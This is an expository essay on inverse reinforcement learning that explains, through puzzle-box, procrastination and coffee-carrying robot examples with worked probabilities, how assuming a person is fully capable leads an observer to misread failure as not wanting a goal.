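# Inferring a Person's Goals When the Person Cannot Do the Task Alone

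## Inferring goals from behaviour: the method and its assumptions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Machine learning researchers developed it to teach machines tasks whose aims are hard to write down, such as driving well. Some of them, most notably Stuart Russell, have since proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values. All of these methods need an assumption about how wants lead to actions, usually that people do, more or less, whatever would get them what they want.

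A woman tries to open a locked puzzle box for ten minutes, then puts it down and walks away. She may not have cared much about what was inside, or she may have cared a great deal but been unable to open it. Her movements could be exactly the same in both cases, yet a helper should leave her alone in the first and offer a hint in the second.

### The parts of the problem

The formal version of this scene has five parts. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the position of each panel, whether the lid is open, and how long she has been trying. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as pressing the left panel, or putting the box down and leaving. The *transition function*, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For the box, this function describes the mechanism. Pressing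 the left panel does nothing until the bottom panel has slid across, and after that it releases the lid.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action. Hers might be to try the panels one by one and leave after ten minutes without progress. A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number for how much she values it, perhaps a large positive number for having the contents and a small negative one for every minute of fiddling. In this framework, the reward function represents her goals.

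Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and searches for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the behaviour it starts with as "observed, optimal behavior". Most of the trouble with the woman and her box comes from the assumption that the behaviour is optimal.

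There is an ambiguity here even for someone who never makes a mistake. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour at all, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the field, points out. Ng and Russell's answer was to prefer reward functions under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and to keep the rewards small. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on picking a single winner. They assigned a probability to every candidate reward function and updated those probabilities with Bayes' rule:

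P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The prior, P(R), is how plausible the reward function R was before any behaviour was observed. The likelihood, P(behaviour | R), is how probable the observed behaviour would be if R were what the person wanted. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the reward functions sum to one. For a series of actions, the likelihood is a product with one factor per step, because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows a fixed policy. They also showed that the older method is a special case of theirs, in which the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known and the method returns the single most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero.

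The prior can encode a hunch about what people tend to want. Only the likelihood describes how wants become actions, so any mistake about what the woman can do or what she knows enters the inference through the likelihood.

### The Boltzmann-rational likelihood

Most work in the area uses some version of one formula:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b; R)), where the sum runs over every available action b

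Q(s, a; R) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then takes the best action at every later step. An agent that follows the formula is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a; R)). Better actions are more likely, and β controls how much more likely. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. As β grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action.

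When an agent chooses between two options and one is better by one unit of reward, it takes the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Ramachandran and Amir interpret their version of β as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose good actions. On this reading, the model represents a person's competence only through this single number.

*Human irrationality* (2021) called the formula the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still presents it as the standard model of human decision-making. The 2026 paper deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and a reward function is fitted to their choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the common version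 for pairwise comparisons has no adjustable β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1.

There is a decent argument for the popular Boltzmann formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that if an observer knows only that a person's choices earn some satisfactory amount of reward on average, the formula is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds the least information beyond that fact. This is a reason to prefer it over other ways of spreading probability across a set of options. It does not help decide which options belong in the set, or whether the person knows what they are worth, because the derivation takes both as given.

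Choosing β is a separate practical problem. In the two-option case, the probability that the agent takes the worse option is about 5% at β = 3 and about 1 in 22,000 at β = 10. An observer who assumes β = 10 and sees one slip will find almost any other explanation more plausible, including that the person preferred the worse option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the paper's simulations, overestimating β damaged the inference more than underestimating it. A cautious designer therefore sets β low to allow for slips, but the woman who left the box closed may not have slipped.

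### What the formula takes for granted

Filling in the formula means making four assumptions about the person, and each one sits in a particular part of it.

- She knows how the world works. Q depends on the real transition function, so the model credits her with knowledge of the mechanism inside the box. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on IRL with faulty models of people, give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes full information, the best explanation for the trip is that they fancied a walk.
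- She can perform every action. The sum in the denominator covers everything the environment permits, whether or not her fingers can manage it. *I Know What You Meant* (2020), which concerns robots that assist disabled users, notes that IRL traditionally treats every feasible trajectory as one the person could have produced, although physical limits vary greatly from one user to the next.
- She finds the best plan. Q is the value of an action given perfect play from then on, and the model hands her that value free of charge. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) identifies this as a significant limitation: the probability of an action depends on what the action is truly worth and takes no account of what it costs to find that out.
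- She errs only at random. Each departure from the best action is a fresh accident, and expensive accidents are rarer than cheap ones. Someone who makes the same expensive mistake every time, for the same reason, doesn't fit.

Together, these assumptions form what can be called the *fully capable model*, in which the person knows the best plan and can carry it out, apart from random slips.

Ramachandran and Amir counted it among the advantages of their method that the demonstrator need not be infallible, and this was real progress over the strict optimality assumed in the original problem. But a single β has to represent the demonstrator's rationality in every task, so it cannot accurately describe a woman who drives superbly and is hopeless with puzzle boxes.

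An obvious fix is to let β vary, so that it is high when she is behind the wheel and low when she is at the box. Researchers have tried versions of this. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, for instance, adjusts β to the likely reliability of each piece of feedback. But a β of zero makes every action equally likely whatever she wants. With β near zero at the box, her leaving no longer counts as evidence that she didn't want the contents, and neither do her ten minutes of effort count as evidence that she did. Drawing no conclusion is safer than drawing the wrong one, but a friend watching the same scene would probably have learned something from it.

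This problem is an instance of *misspecification*, which means that the model doesn't include the process that actually produced the data. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it only distributes probability among the processes the model includes. Steinhardt and Evans explain that if a model wrongly assumes a person is able to take an action, it treats their failure to take it as a choice and may infer that they place a high value on *not* taking it.

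They also ran a small simulation of how the error changes as evidence comes in. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait, which leaves it unchanged. Finishing earns a reward whose size the observer has to infer. Alice waits until the last possible day to do the work. One model assumes she acts optimally apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, this model assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does it, the estimate returns to roughly what it was before any observations, because the model can explain the whole sequence only as very heavy noise.

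A second model also allows for Alice being a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives immediate costs so much extra weight that she keeps putting off work she intends to do. That model never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Alice doesn't lack ability or knowledge, so her case differs from the puzzle box, but it is relevant because, for six days, more data made the misspecified model more certain of something false, even with a free noise parameter.

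People seem to handle this better. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave human subjects the same observations of choices as their model and asked the subjects to infer preferences. The subjects explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour, and apparently took those departures into account when judging what the person wanted. So people's choices can still be useful evidence of what they want, depending on which explanations the observer considers.

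### Three ways to fall short

*Non-omniscience* means that a person does not know, and cannot work out, everything they need to get what they want. It applies to everyone nearly all the time. When inferring someone's goals, it helps to separate three limits that can each leave a box on the table closed.

She may know exactly what to do but be physically unable to do it. The catch needs two panels held down at once while a third slides, and she has arthritis in one hand. This is a physical limit rather than a gap in her knowledge, but it belongs here because her behaviour looks the same in both cases and can be misread in the same way.

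A person trying to open a puzzle box may wrongly believe she can't. Perhaps someone told her it was glued shut, or she tried a similar one last year and decided she was no good at them. Her hands are fine, and the solution might take only two moves. She stops because she expects further effort to be wasted, which would be reasonable if her belief were true.

Or she may be unable to find the solution. She can move every panel and is sure that the box opens, but opening it takes fourteen steps in the one order that works. Even if she knows all the rules of the puzzle, she may be unable to search through the possibilities in the time she is willing to give it.

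These cases call for different help. The woman with arthritis needs physical help. The one who thinks the box is glued needs to be told that it isn't, and a hint about the eleventh step would mean little to her. The one who is lost in the sequence needs that hint, and encouragement wouldn't help her. A helper who has inferred only that the woman wants the contents and that something went wrong is better off than one who thinks she doesn't want them, but still doesn't know what to do.

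### Imitating and assisting

How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. An *imitator* learns a policy similar to the person's. Given the scene with the box, a good imitator fiddles for ten minutes and walks away. It doesn't need to infer whether she wanted the contents, so it can't be wrong about that. But even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the person it imitates, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

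An *assistant* has to get past that limit. It takes an estimate of what the person wants and pursues that goal with its own abilities, which may include opening puzzle boxes. A reward function is attractive here because, in principle, it carries over from one agent to another. Ng and Russell called it the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the assistant's position as a game in which person and machine are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which the machine doesn't know at the start.

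An assistant is most useful when the person can't do the task alone. If the woman can open the box by herself, the assistant saves her a few minutes, but if she can't, it can give her something she would otherwise never have had. These are also the cases in which the model that assumes the person is fully capable is false. A designer therefore can't treat the model's errors as small and evenly spread, because they are concentrated in the cases that justify having an assistant.

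Steinhardt and Evans give an example that shows how imitating a person differs from assisting them. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time, which may be good enough for an imitator. But if a short cut to the goal appeared, the model would predict that the person would carry on with the boring task, and an assistant built on it would have no reason to mention the short cut. The usual test, accuracy in predicting what people do next, would not reliably expose the mistake. A model that includes the goal could in principle be right on all 100 days, but a minor error about how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%, and the test would then favour the model that is wrong about what the person wants.

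## How giving up is misread as not wanting

With some example numbers, we can calculate how badly an observer can misread the woman who leaves the puzzle box closed. Suppose the contents are worth either 10 to her or nothing, and the observer initially considers these equally likely. Each try at the lid subtracts 1 for her time and irritation, and quitting is worth 0. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The observer judges each choice separately, comparing the value to her of one try with the value of quitting.

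If a person looks at a box and gives up, what an observer should conclude depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed, which has nothing to do with what she wants.

### What one quit is evidence of

If a try always succeeds, trying is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to her if she wants the contents and −1 if she doesn't. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability that she quits in each case:

P(quit | wants) = 1 / (1 + e⁹) ≈ 0.00012

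P(quit | does not want) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

The even prior cancels out of Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(wants | quit) = 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.73) ≈ 0.0002

So a single quit cuts the probability that she wants the contents from 50% to about 0.02%. This reasoning is sound given the premise, because a woman who wanted the contents and could get them by trying once would walk away about once in 8,000 times.

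Now suppose a try succeeds only 5% of the time, and she knows it. If she wants the contents, trying is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so quitting is sensible, and she quits 62% of the time. If she doesn't want them, she quits 73% of the time. The probability that she wants the contents, given that she quit, is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.73), or about 46%. The observer has learned almost nothing from her quitting, because she would probably have quit whether or not she wanted the contents.

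An observer may also not know which of the two abilities the woman has. If it considers them equally likely, the probability that she quits if she wants the contents is the average of 0.00012 and 0.62, or 0.31. The probability that she wants the contents, given that she quit, is then about 30%. Seeing her quit also raises the observer's probability that she rarely succeeds from 50% to 65%.

Suppose a helper can always open the box for her, with a penalty of 1 for doing so. If P is the probability that she wants the contents, opening the box is worth 10P − 1 on average, so the helper should open it whenever P is above 10%. This calculation leaves out whether she would accept the help.

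| Assumed chance that a try succeeds | Probability that she wants the contents, after one quit | Value of opening the box for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 41% | 3.1 |
| 20% | 27% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.4% | −0.8 |
| 100% | 0.02% | −1.0 |
| 5% or 100%, equally likely | 30% | 2.0 |

The helper that uses the fully capable model leaves the box closed. Before she did anything, P was 50% and opening the box was worth 4, so this helper would have opened the box if it had not watched her, and watching her made it less useful.

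The estimate of her ability can be rough, though. If her true chance of success is 5%, a helper that estimates it at 20% still opens the box. It would decide differently only if its estimate exceeded about 34%.

More observations of the same kind would not correct the fully capable model's error. Suppose the observer considers every possible value for the contents and records only whether she tries, over a thousand identical boxes. Contents worth 10 that she gets one time in twenty produce the same choices as contents worth 0.5 that she gets every time, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. An observer that assumes tries always succeed will become very sure that the contents are worth 0.5.

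A helper can also err by underestimating the person. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that choosing any particular model of how people fall short is a big assumption, and that a wrong choice can lead to arbitrarily bad performance. If the woman's tries always succeed but the helper assumes 5% do, it will open the box for someone who almost certainly has no interest in it, and waste 1. If 5% succeed but the helper assumes all do, it loses 3.6 on average. With these numbers it is safer to underestimate her, but only because the penalty for opening the box is small. If the penalty were 5, even a helper that knew the true odds would leave the box closed.

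### Failed tries as evidence of wanting

If she instead tries twice, fails both times and then quits, an observer that knows the 5% figure should now think it more likely than not that she wants the contents.

A woman tries with probability 0.378 if she wants them and 0.269 if she doesn't, so each try multiplies the odds that she wants them by 0.378 / 0.269, or 1.404. The failures don't change the odds, because a try fails 95% of the time whether or not she wants them. Quitting multiplies the odds by 0.851. Starting from even odds, two failed tries and a quit give odds of 1.404 × 1.404 × 0.851 ≈ 1.68, or a probability of about 63%. Five failed tries and a quit would give 82%.

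The figure rises because trying takes effort. Someone with no use for the contents gains nothing from that effort, so every attempt is evidence that she had a reason to make it. A friend watching her struggle with the lid would probably conclude the same without calculating anything.

This calculation assumes that her own estimate of her chances stays at 5%. Most people would lower their estimate after failing, which would slightly change what we can infer from their quitting.

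The calculation also depends on the noise in the formula. At a 5% chance of success, a try is a mistake even for a woman who wants the contents, because it is worth −0.5 to her. The formula treats her two tries as slips, and counts them as evidence of wanting because they are smaller slips if she wants the contents than if she doesn't, in which case each try would lose her a full point. With β = 3, the same two tries and a quit would give a 93% probability that she wants the contents, instead of 63%. The result favours wanting for any positive β, but the exact figure deserves little weight. The calculation also includes only two possible goals. If she might simply enjoy fiddling with boxes, her tries would support that explanation as well.

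The fully capable model cannot process a failed try. If tries always succeed, a failure has probability zero under every goal, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. A designer would presumably fix this by setting the chance of success to 99%. But two failures and a quit would still leave the probability that she wants the contents at about 0.3%, and she would have to fail seven times before quitting to bring it above 50%. If each try works 99% of the time, seven failures in a row have a probability of one in a hundred trillion. That should discredit the 99%, but the model allows no other value, and the failures cancel when the goals are compared because they are equally improbable whatever she wants. The observer that allowed for both abilities does much better, because one failure rules out the possibility that tries always succeed. After two failures and a quit, this observer also puts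 the probability that she wants the contents at 63%.

Some designers of assistance robots already treat failure as a clue to what a person wants. *MindHelper* (2026), a benchmark for such robots, includes tasks in which the robot must infer an unstated goal from cues such as a person searching for an object or repeatedly failing at an action. The robot must then complete the step the person can't. It should also stay silent when nobody needs help.

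This works only if the record includes the failures. If the observer arrives after the second try, it sees only the person quitting, and the figure drops from 63% to 46%. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine a related problem in real behavioural data, such as data from healthcare. An expert's decision may have been close to optimal given what the expert could see, but look poor because the record omits some of that information. Standard IRL may then learn a misleading reward. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

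### Putting off as another kind of quitting

Steinhardt and Evans published a simulation in which the same error occurs. Alice leaves a tedious paper until the last of nine days, though because she is impatient, not because she is unable to write it.

The misreading starts on the first day. Finishing late carries a tiny penalty that grows with each day, so an Alice without any noise or impatience would either work on the first day, if the reward were worth the effort, or never work at all. Her waiting on day one, like the woman's quitting, is therefore misread as a sign that the reward is small.

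That is why the "Optimal" model, which allows only for noise, came to assign such a high probability to her not caring, while the "Possibly Discounting" model never did. According to Steinhardt and Evans, a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

Alice eventually does the work, which lowers the "Optimal" model's confidence in its conclusion. But if the woman with the box never gets the lid open, no later observation will contradict the conclusion that she didn't care.

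### Is the error an artefact of a toy?

Both examples are very small. The box involves one kind of decision and two possible goals, but a real observer would see far more, such as how carefully the woman studies the panels or whether she swears at them. Steinhardt and Evans consider a similar objection to another of their examples, in which a person does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The objection is that the way the person works might reveal that the work serves a later goal, and a model that understood the goal would then predict the details better.

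They call the objection reasonable but cite a precedent that should worry anyone relying on it. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built on that theory predicted the next word less accurately than simpler models that treated text as a sequence. Judging models only by their predictions can therefore favor one that lacks the right mechanism.

The more general issue is how fast the error in the inferred reward grows as the model of the person gets worse. If tiny errors in the model can ruin the inference, improving the model is of little use, since no model of a person will ever be exact.

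In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones. They measured the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

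Their first theorem applies when actions are continuous. It shows that for any set of observed actions, there is a possible demonstrator whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed ones in every situation, but who would still cause a reward error more than half the largest possible. In the paper's illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether low or high numbers give more reward. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that when low numbers give more reward, they greatly overvalue a tiny region around 1. The observer sees them choose 1 and infers that high numbers give more reward.

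Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that end up in the data. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the damage stays in proportion:

E[(reward error)²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence between actual and assumed choices]

The reward that best fits the person's true policy must be unique, and both the true and the assumed policies must be *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. This rules out people who become less likely to take an action as some reward rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that even a near-optimal policy breaks this condition in a simple navigation problem on a three-by-three grid.

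The puzzle box satisfies both conditions if the contents can be worth anything from 0 to 10, but the theorem's bound is still too loose to be useful. With contents worth 10, the woman quits 62% of the time, while the model that assumes she is fully capable predicts 0.01%, which gives a KL divergence of about 4.9. The constant c is about 0.00012, because a fully capable person almost never walks away from contents worth 9 or 10, so that person's choices hardly distinguish the two values. The bound is therefore roughly 80,000, while the actual squared error, from inferring 0.5 instead of 10, is about 90. The theorem guarantees that small errors in predicted behaviour do limited harm, but treating someone who can't do a task as someone who can produces a large error.

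The paper's experiments fit this reading. In three simulated grids, a demonstrator headed for a goal of unknown value and could settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the demonstrator believed the rate was lower. The reward error grew gradually as the demonstrator's behaviour moved away from the assumed behaviour. The same mistaken belief distorted the inferred reward much more in one grid than in the others, and it had also changed the behaviour more in that grid. So the size of a mistake about ability matters less than how much it changes what the observer expects to see. Assuming a 10% chance of success at the box when the truth is 5% lowers the expected rate of quitting only from 62% to 50%, so the inference still holds.

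Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning to fly gave results like those from the grids. The researchers then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach an off-centre pad.

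This is a real case of people failing to get what they want, and an observer who assumes they are expert pilots has reason to infer the wrong location for the landing pad. As the researchers blended more of the imitated human policy into the observer's model, the error in the inferred reward shrank. This is encouraging, but the improved model contained the behaviour it was meant to explain, and an assistant meeting a new person on a new task wouldn't have that behaviour to draw on. The observer also only had to infer one number. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions don't hold could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

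### Errors about ability and errors about noise

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that squared distance is a poor measure of error. Two reward functions can be very close by that measure yet rank all policies in opposite orders, if the rewards in both are small enough. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, through 0.5, when they are more or less unrelated, to 1, when the rankings are reversed.

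If the assumed transition function differs at all from the true one, the usual models of behaviour provably cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. The transition function includes the chance that a try opens the box, so this result applies to mistakes about the person's ability to open it.

Skalse and Abate allow a reward function to value a try differently according to its outcome. Imagine one woman at the box who values an open lid at 10 and is indifferent to a failed try, and another who values an open lid at −9 and a failed try at 1, perhaps because she likes hard puzzles. At a 5% chance of success, a try is worth 0.5 to both of them before its cost (0.05 × 10 for one, 0.05 × −9 + 0.95 × 1 for the other), so they behave identically. If tries always succeeded, a try would be worth 10 to one and −9 to the other, and no single estimate based on their identical behavior could be close to both.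 With more extreme values, even a slight change in the chance of success produces the same conflict.

Even an observer that knows the 5% figure has some reason to care about this, because a helper who opens the box raises the chance of success to 100%.

The theorem relies on cases as strange as the second woman's. It is a worst-case result, so one pair of awkward reward functions is enough to void the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid the problem, provided that the true one stays in the set. The calculation with the box was restricted in this way to two goals, which is why a helper could be wrong about her ability by a factor of four and still act correctly. That result is reassuring only to the extent that one is confident the allowed goals include people's real ones.

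An error in β has no such effect in their analysis, because it multiplies every reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point. An error in β does matter somewhat when there is little data. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested every combination of four true and four assumed values of β, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. The effect depended on the number of demonstrations, and slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was better than overestimating it. Still, the fully capable model can adjust only β, whose errors do the least harm in theory, while its assumption about what people can do stays fixed.

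Other work from 2026 gives some support to the more hopeful view. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an error bound for rewards learned from pairwise comparisons. In this bound, errors in the learner's model of the world add a separate term to the usual error from limited data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports that correcting for biased feedback improved the learned reward even when the bias was detected imperfectly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee for experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to their true one. The woman's behaviour fits contents worth 0.5 when they are actually worth 10, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover her. Even if it did, the learned reward would only be guaranteed to transfer about as well as the expert's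 own performance, which is little use to someone who needs help because her own performance is poor.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person already acts well. In one version, it assumes only that the person is a *no-regret learner*, whose average shortfall from the best available policy shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn which action is best for the person by predicting a reward function that puts all the value on whatever the person did last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each action.

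If a woman wants the contents of the box but has a 5% chance of getting them, her best action is to leave it alone, so she has no regret when she quits. The simple method infers that she values leaving the box alone, and that inference is correct by the theorem's standard.

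## What the person is able to do

The Boltzmann formula compares what a person did with everything else the observer thinks they could have done. If arthritis keeps the woman from working the catch on the puzzle box and the observer overlooks this, it will compare her quitting with opening the box, which she could not do.

The *choice set* is the set of behaviours that a particular person could actually have produced. It enters the likelihood through the denominator. For a whole course of behaviour, or *trajectory*, the formula is

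P(ξ | R, C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′)), where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ in the choice set C

Here ξ is what the person did and R(ξ) is its reward. Any alternative in C with a high reward under R enlarges the denominator, which makes the observed behaviour less probable and so counts against R. It should count against R only if the person could have taken that alternative.

### The user who spills the coffee

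*I Know What You Meant* gives the example of a user who wants to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright by steering it with a joystick. The arm has many joints and the joystick is hard to master, so even the user's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes users can demonstrate any trajectory compares this attempt with a full range of alternatives, most of which spill less, and infers that the user wanted to spill the coffee.

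An example with invented numbers shows how much the robot's inference depends on the alternatives. The robot considers two goals equally likely. Each quarter of a cup spilled loses the user a point under one goal and gains the user a point under the other. With β = 1, the user demonstrates a 75% spill. The user's only actual alternative was to tip out the whole cup.

| Spills the robot thinks the user could have produced | Probability that the user wants the coffee kept in, after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations |
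|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 75%, 100% (the truth) | 73% | 95% |
| 50%, 75%, 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 27% | 5% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% | 5% | 0.01% |

In this example, the odds that the user was trying to save the coffee rather than waste it depend only on how many alternatives spill more than the user did, which raises the odds, and how many spill less, which lowers them.

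The robot that assumes the person could spill any amount from 0% to 100% won't favour the right goal at any value of β. Lowering β raises the 12% probability it gives to the person not wanting to spill towards 50%, but never past it, because at every β above zero a 75% spill is more likely from someone who wants to spill.

Estimating β along with the goal doesn't help here either, though it does help with other kinds of inexperience. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) treats a person's expertise as a single number that determines how random their actions are, and infers it together with their preferences. In the paper's simulations, joint inference gave errors about a hundred times smaller, on average, than inference from wrong assumptions about the person. This approach suits a novice who sometimes steers well and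 sometimes badly, but not the coffee user, who tilts the cup the same way every time.

### Overestimating and underestimating ability

A robot will never know a person's choice set exactly, so *I Know What You Meant* examines whether it is better to overestimate or underestimate it. The analysis assumes that the person is perfectly rational (β goes to infinity) and always gives the best demonstration they can; that the robot's assumed choice set includes whatever the robot observed the person do; and that no two trajectories earn the same reward. Under these assumptions, each candidate reward function either predicts the demonstration with certainty or rules it out.

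Under these assumptions, adding alternatives to the assumed choice set can only eliminate reward functions. Compared with an ideal learner who knows the true choice set, a robot that overestimates what the person can do therefore keeps the same candidates or fewer and is at least as confident, while one that underestimates it keeps the same candidates or more and is at least as uncertain.

If the robot overestimates what the person can do, its set of possible trajectories may include one that the person would have preferred but couldn't produce. In the worst case, the person's true goal then fails to explain what they did, another goal explains it perfectly, and the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal. If the robot underestimates what the person can do, in the worst case its set contains only the demonstration. Every goal explains a choice from a set of one equally well, so the robot's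 beliefs don't change.

That is a good argument for caution, but its assumptions matter more than they might seem to. The claim about confidence follows from counting the surviving reward functions, so it needs a roughly even prior. It also fails once the robot allows for errors. In the table, a robot that wrongly assumes the user can achieve a 50% spill ends up 50% confident, compared with 73% for the ideal learner. If this robot had assumed perfect rationality, the same mistake would have made it rule out both goals, because 75% is neither the smallest nor the largest spill in its assumed set.

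Underestimating a person's ability can also mislead the robot. Suppose a skilled user who could produce any of the five spills wants to spill the coffee but stops at three quarters by mistake, which has a 23% chance under the formula. A robot that knows the user's skill gives a 12% probability that they wanted to keep the coffee in. A robot that thinks the user could only have spilled 75% or 100% gives that a 73% probability. The guarantee that an underestimating robot at worst learns nothing depends on the person always doing their best.

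### Waiting for the person to show their range

People who are trying to teach a robot something repeat their best attempt rather than show everything they can do. A robot that avoids guessing by limiting the choice set to what the person has demonstrated so far may therefore leave out things the person can do, even if it waits for more demonstrations.

*I Know What You Meant* puts a bound on this. Scale the rewards so that the best trajectory in the choice set earns 1 and the worst earns 0, and let n be the number of trajectories in it. The probability that a Boltzmann-rational person shows the worst one at least once in N demonstrations is at most

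1 − [(n − 2 + exp β) / (n − 1 + exp β)]^N

With two options, tilting the cup or turning it upside down, and β = 5, the chance that the robot sees the worst trajectory at least once is 29% after 50 demonstrations. Reaching 95% would take about 450. The robot needs to see the worst trajectory because comparing it with the tilted cup reveals the user's intention. Without that comparison, the robot is in the situation shown in the first row of the table and learns nothing, however many tilted cups it sees.

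The bound is very sensitive to β. At β = 1, ten demonstrations would be enough for a 95% chance. So waiting works tolerably when the teacher is careless but fails when the teacher is careful, even though careful teachers are presumably the most worth learning from.

Asking for particular demonstrations might be quicker. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, note that people give too few demonstrations of the parts of a task that are physically difficult or mentally tiring. Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, treats them as poorly specified, explains in plain language which features are unclear, and asks for demonstrations of them. This recovered the reward much better than random questions or passive collection did. But a fixed physical limit can make demonstrations as consistent as a strong preference can. Someone who spills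 three quarters of the cup every time shows little variation, so the robot might well treat the spill as clearly specified. Even if it asked for another demonstration, the user would spill again.

### Alternatives built from the behaviour itself

The method in *I Know What You Meant* constructs a choice set out of the demonstrations. It assumes that the person's own attempts mark the limit of their ability, and that they could also have done things that were similar or simpler. For each demonstration, it generates three kinds of alternative:

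- A *noisy* version bends the trajectory by a small random amount, as if the user had pressed the joystick up when they meant to press right.
- A *sparse* version stays close to the original path but uses fewer joystick commands. The method finds it by minimising the distance from the original plus a penalty on the total amount of input. It represents someone who paid less attention.
- A *consistent* version also stays close to the original, but with a penalty on changes of input from one moment to the next. Holding the joystick steady is easier than tilting the arm, correcting the cup and tilting again.

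A user who makes fewer corrections while carrying coffee will usually spill more of it. Compared with carrying the cup that way, the real demonstration looks like an effort to keep it level, so the robot can infer that a perfectly level cup would be even better. The method is meant to supply the 100% spill from the table, which the user never showed.

The researchers first tried this on simulated people with built-in limits. In one environment, the person steered a point towards a goal while avoiding lava, but could see only a short distance. Two others were standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with a cap on how often the person could change their input. In the fourth, the person had to get three cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. The candidate reward functions came from a short hand-written list.

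The method inferred the simulated person's goal from demonstrations that fell short of it, at different levels of rationality. A robot that assumed the person was fully able was overconfident compared with one that knew which choices the person really had. The new method erred towards caution, as did a simpler method that used only the noisy alternatives.

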